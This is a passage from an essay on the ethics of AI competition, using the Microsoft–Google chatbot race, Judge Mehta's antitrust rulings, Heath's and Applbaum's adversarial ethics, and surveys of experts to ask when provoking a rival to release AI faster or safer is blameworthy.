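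### What Judge Mehta found

Mehta found that Google's contracts had given other companies, including Microsoft and Apple, less reason to invest and innovate in search. But he was not persuaded that the contracts had discouraged Google itself from innovating. He called the evidence that Google had held back new technologies "sparse," and wrote that the company "has not sat still despite its dominant market share."

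He made one exception, for Bard, which he called "a clear example of Google responding to competition." Elsewhere in the opinion he described the arrival of this kind of AI in search as "perhaps the clearest example of competition advancing search quality." He also found that Google had "accelerated" its public pilot of Bard, which went further than Reid, who had denied that Google rushed it.

This quotation helps Microsoft's defenders less than it seems to. Mehta described Bard as a direct response to Microsoft's announcement, although Bard came a day earlier, so he presumably meant that Google saw the announcement coming. He didn't need to separate the new Bing's effect from ChatGPT's, since both were competition. The testimony he cited in that paragraph covers Bard's timing and what Microsoft's product did, but doesn't measure whether search had improved. He didn't discuss there whether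 Google had been right to wait, and he held that he didn't need to make any finding about anticompetitive intent.

A competition lawyer can read that paragraph as good news, because a monopolist finally had to respond to a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues saw the same week as competitive pressure starting a dangerous race. They can agree on all the facts, because the lawyer cares whether customers got something new sooner and the safety researcher cares what the company skipped to deliver it. Google gave its customers something new and overruled its reviewers to do it, so the facts support both readings.

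A year later, Mehta had to decide what Google must do to restore competition. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, he wrote that the new AI had "changed the course of this case." He found the market for it highly competitive. Google's witnesses agreed, and one said she had never seen fiercer competition in some 20 years in technology. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he barred it from exclusive deals for its search engine and AI apps and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, including AI companies.

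His job was to protect competition, and nobody had asked him to decide whether competition among AI companies was safe. He treated it as the best hope of weakening Google's dominance in search.

### Who gained from Google's response

By 2025 Nadella's promises had come partly true, though mostly not because of Bing. Users seem to have gained. According to Google's own measurements, people who saw its AI summaries searched more and were more satisfied with the results, and Americans were making 1.5% to 2% more Google searches than before the summaries appeared. But satisfied users may not notice when a confidently worded summary is wrong.

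Publishers may have ended up worse off, as Mehta cited some evidence that people click on fewer ordinary links when Google shows a summary above them, although a website cited in the summary gets more clicks than it would as an ordinary link. He declined to make Google give publishers more choice over how it uses their work, because that was unrelated to its illegal conduct.

Advertisers had also gained little from the contest. They pay mainly to appear beside searches by people who want to buy something, and Google had not yet lost many of those searches to chatbots.

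No rival had taken any of Google's share of search, and Mehta thought the AI summaries might even have strengthened its position. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024, while Google's Gemini, the successor to Bard, had 7% and Anthropic's Claude had 3%. Microsoft's Copilot and the start-up Perplexity shared the rest. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because people were asking chatbots. He thought companies like OpenAI and Perplexity might seriously challenge Google for its place in that browser, but he didn't think established companies could.

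Microsoft's defenders can rightly reply that a competitor doesn't have to win to be useful, because it may still push the winner to move faster. But the pressure on Google came mainly from OpenAI. If forcing Google to respond was a public service, OpenAI deserves more of the credit than Microsoft, and there is no sign that OpenAI was trying to force a response.

### When it is fair to force a rival's hand

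Joseph Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), explains why people find competition morally puzzling. Most moral rules, such as the rule against littering on a train, exist to stop people from making each other worse off. Competitions are deliberately set up so that people do make each other worse off. If every runner trains three hours a day, a less talented runner can gain by training for four, and then the more talented runners have to do the same. The most talented runner still wins, but everyone is more tired. Similarly, when one shop cuts its price to clear its stock, its rival has to follow, and both earn less.

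Society puts up with this because outsiders benefit. Spectators see better races and customers pay lower prices. Competition produces those benefits by forcing rivals to respond, so on Heath's view there is nothing wrong with forcing a response as such. He also notes that antitrust law widely forbids competitors from agreeing to stop. If Microsoft and Google had agreed in January 2023 to hold back their chatbots for a year, they might have had to defend the agreement in court, however good their reasons.

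But an athlete who takes steroids forces her rivals to respond too. Heath thinks steroids differ from training only in their results, because training usually makes athletes healthier while steroids harm their health. He calls a contest a "race to the top" if outsiders gain more from it than the competitors lose, and otherwise a "race to the bottom." He thinks the rules determine which kind of race it is, whatever the competitors intend.

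If Heath is right, it doesn't matter that Nadella wanted to make Google "dance", because competitors are supposed to want to beat each other, and any benefit to the public is a by-product. Nadella would then not be to blame for provoking a rival, but he also wouldn't deserve credit for any service to the public.

The more important question is whether Microsoft and Google competed like athletes who train or like athletes who take steroids. Microsoft's engineers were doing the equivalent of training when they worked out how to connect a chatbot to a search index and show its sources. Google came closer to doping when it lowered the fairness score that a product needed. In one way this was worse than doping, which mostly damages the athlete's own body, because a company that cuts its testing puts other people at risk.

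Heath later turned this idea into a general rule for managers. As Steinberg (2017) explains it in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, managers must not profit in ways that perfect competition would rule out. Perfect competition is an imaginary market in which buyers know exactly what they are getting, no seller is big enough to set the price, and nobody can push costs onto outsiders. So a firm may beat its rivals on quality and price, but it mustn't profit from its customers' ignorance or from harm to people who never agreed to the risk. *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, stresses that Heath bases this rule on efficiency, not on rights or fairness.

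Steinberg argues that Heath's rule doesn't apply in the real world, where markets are never perfect. The search market, where one company handles nine searches out of ten, is very far from perfect. Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, object that Heath's approach would allow significant harms even in a perfect market. In real markets, they add, it is either too demanding of managers or not demanding enough. This is a serious problem for using Heath's approach to judge an AI race, because the people most worried about the race care much more about harm than about efficiency. But his rule can be useful here without covering all of business ethics, because a firm that breaks it by exploiting its customers' ignorance can't defend itself by saying that it was only competing.

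Arthur Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, is more suspicious of competitors in general. His main example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI and then, just as professionally, each faction of the French Revolution. Applbaum builds the best defence of Sanson he can and finds that it is much like the ones lawyers, politicians and business executives give for their own jobs. He concludes that institutions and roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong.

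The usual reply is that everyone benefits if each person pushes their own side and lets the system balance the results. Before accepting this, Applbaum wants the defender to show how the balancing works and that the conditions for it hold. The defender must also explain why a good system permits this particular person to do this particular thing. A society may benefit from having many conflicting opinions, for example, but that doesn't justify someone in spreading an opinion they know to be false.

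Launching a better search engine passes this test because it wouldn't be wrong for anyone to do it, so Microsoft needs no special permission. Releasing a chatbot with too little testing fails, because if that would be wrong for a charity or a hobbyist, it is just as wrong for a company with a rival.

Applbaum also considers the plea that if one person doesn't do a bad thing, somebody else will. He thinks it is sometimes true but justifies very little. A stronger plea is that somebody else will do something even worse. This would justify a good deal if it were true, but he thinks it is false. His example is a political campaign that slanders its opponent. He may be too quick to reject the stronger plea for AI companies, since some are less careful than others. But Microsoft couldn't have used it in 2023, because its main rival in search had been more cautious.

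### Whether hurried AI harms outsiders

Defenders of competition deny that hurrying was wrong, so their defence depends largely on whether an AI race hurts anyone besides the racers. Askell and colleagues explained in 2019 how it could. Companies in most industries make their products reasonably safe because customers avoid dangerous ones, victims sue, and regulators punish carelessness. All three incentives are weaker for AI. Most customers can't tell how safe a complex AI system is, so they can't refuse to buy an unsafe one or insist on paying less for it.

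Some of the victims may not be customers. Askell and colleagues cited a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. The fault endangered pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in which cars others bought. They also cited Microsoft, which had argued in 2018 that people could misuse facial recognition and had called for regulation to make every company invest in safeguards. So well before it launched the new Bing, Microsoft had recognised that competition won't always make a technology safe.

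Askell and colleagues admitted that their argument depends on companies gaining some advantage by going first. If companies do better by waiting and copying, they have little reason to cut their testing. Since then, ChatGPT came first and had 85% of the market two years later, which suggests a large advantage, but Bing beat Google to an AI search engine and gained almost nothing.

Competition can also make AI safer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that safety is hard to separate from quality when a product fails often and its customers notice. A chatbot that makes things up is annoying as well as dangerous, and a company that solved the problem would gain a big advantage over its rivals. Trout expects fierce competition to produce plenty of investment in that sort of safety, but not much protection against rare catastrophes, because a company that spends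 money on preventing one has nothing to show its customers. The money would otherwise have made its next model more capable, and a start-up losing billions can't risk falling behind. He writes that for such risks "competition is driving a race to the bottom."

As evidence, Trout cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous abilities, or run them only after releasing a model. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The reports are the better evidence, because researchers in most fields would probably like more research on safety. Trout has an interest in the conclusion, because he works for a company that insures AI and he recommends making some AI insurance compulsory. But the mechanism he describes is common in other markets. Customers will soon force a restaurant that gives people food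 poisoning every week to clean its kitchen, but they will probably never find out that it has no fire exit.

Trout's distinction helps Microsoft. Most of what went wrong with the chatbots of early 2023 was frequent, visible and embarrassing, and the companies quickly suffered for it, as Google's shareholders did after Bard gave a wrong answer about a telescope. The competition defence is therefore fairly strong for the products Nadella was talking about. It weakens as AI becomes more capable, because customers may then not see the most important failures until it is too late.

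In a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and can revise them after reading each other's reasons. The experts rated "competitive dynamics" among the five most severe of 24 risks. The researchers defined it as a race in which companies or states develop and release AI quickly to gain an advantage, and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

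The experts who rated this risk put the chance of it causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% on average if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at about 7% if they made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the danger. That drop was one of the largest among the 24 risks. The experts thought that AI users and the general public were the most exposed to AI's risks, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI were the most responsible for dealing with them.

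These percentages summarise opinions that nobody can yet check against what happened. "Catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a threshold lower than the paper loss to Google's shareholders after Bard gave one wrong answer. And when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three biggest worries, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most common answers. Still, the survey makes it hard to argue that only the racers have anything to lose.

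Another of the five most severe risks was "power centralization," in which a few groups that control powerful AI end up with most of the power and wealth. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, slightly higher than the chance they gave the race itself. A competition lawyer could fairly say that antitrust law exists to prevent this danger, and that letting Google alone decide when to release AI would have its own risks. Safety researchers who want less racing therefore need a way to slow companies down without leaving one of them in charge. Rules that bind every company could do that, but a challenger that chooses not to compete with a monopolist leaves the monopolist in charge.

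### Provoking rivals to be safer

Suppose a carmaker builds a much safer car, then crashes its rivals' cars into a wall on television and publishes the results. Its chief executive says she hopes the others will come out and show that they can build a safe car, and that she wants people to know she made them do it. She has also worked out that building safer cars will cost them far more than it cost her, because they sell more cars.

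She is provoking her rivals as deliberately as Nadella provoked Google. She also wants the credit, and looks forward to her rivals having to spend money. But hardly anyone would think worse of her, except perhaps for being a little vain. If her rivals respond by fitting better brakes, her provocation will have made people safer.

Anthropic says it is trying to do something similar for AI by starting a "race to the top" in which companies have to compete to build the safest systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described this as pushing other companies to do the right thing by setting an example. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models gained more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a comparable policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

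It is as hard to tell whether Anthropic caused this as whether Microsoft prompted Google to act. Governments were also pressing the companies for safety policies in the autumn of 2023, and OpenAI and Google had their own safety researchers who wanted such policies.

Critics raise the more basic objection that Anthropic competes on capability as well as safety. It sells some of the most capable models in the world, and each one gives its rivals a reason to build a better one faster. They can copy its safety policy and still hurry to match its products. A company might sincerely want to provoke only the first response, but it can foresee the second. Trout's argument also suggests that because companies compete over what customers can see, a race to the top might produce many polished safety documents and polite chatbots, but little of the research that would prevent a rare disaster. If Heath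 is right that rules make a contest healthy, one company's good intentions won't be enough.

These objections are about how well the plan works. Few of Anthropic's critics would complain that it was trying to change its rivals' behaviour, and most would be delighted if it succeeded. So people who condemn Nadella can't consistently object to provoking a rival as such, only to what he was provoking Google to do.

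Provocation may still make a moral difference. Most people would admire the carmaker more than a competitor who built an equally safe car but didn't care whether anyone copied it. If she deserves some extra credit for trying to spread a good practice, someone who tries to spread a bad one should get some extra blame. The carmaker also told her rivals what she wanted from them, whereas Nadella only invited Google to come out and dance, and Google could have responded well or badly. If he had dared Google to publish its safety tests before releasing Bard, the provocation would have been just as deliberate, but people who worry about an AI race would probably have approved.
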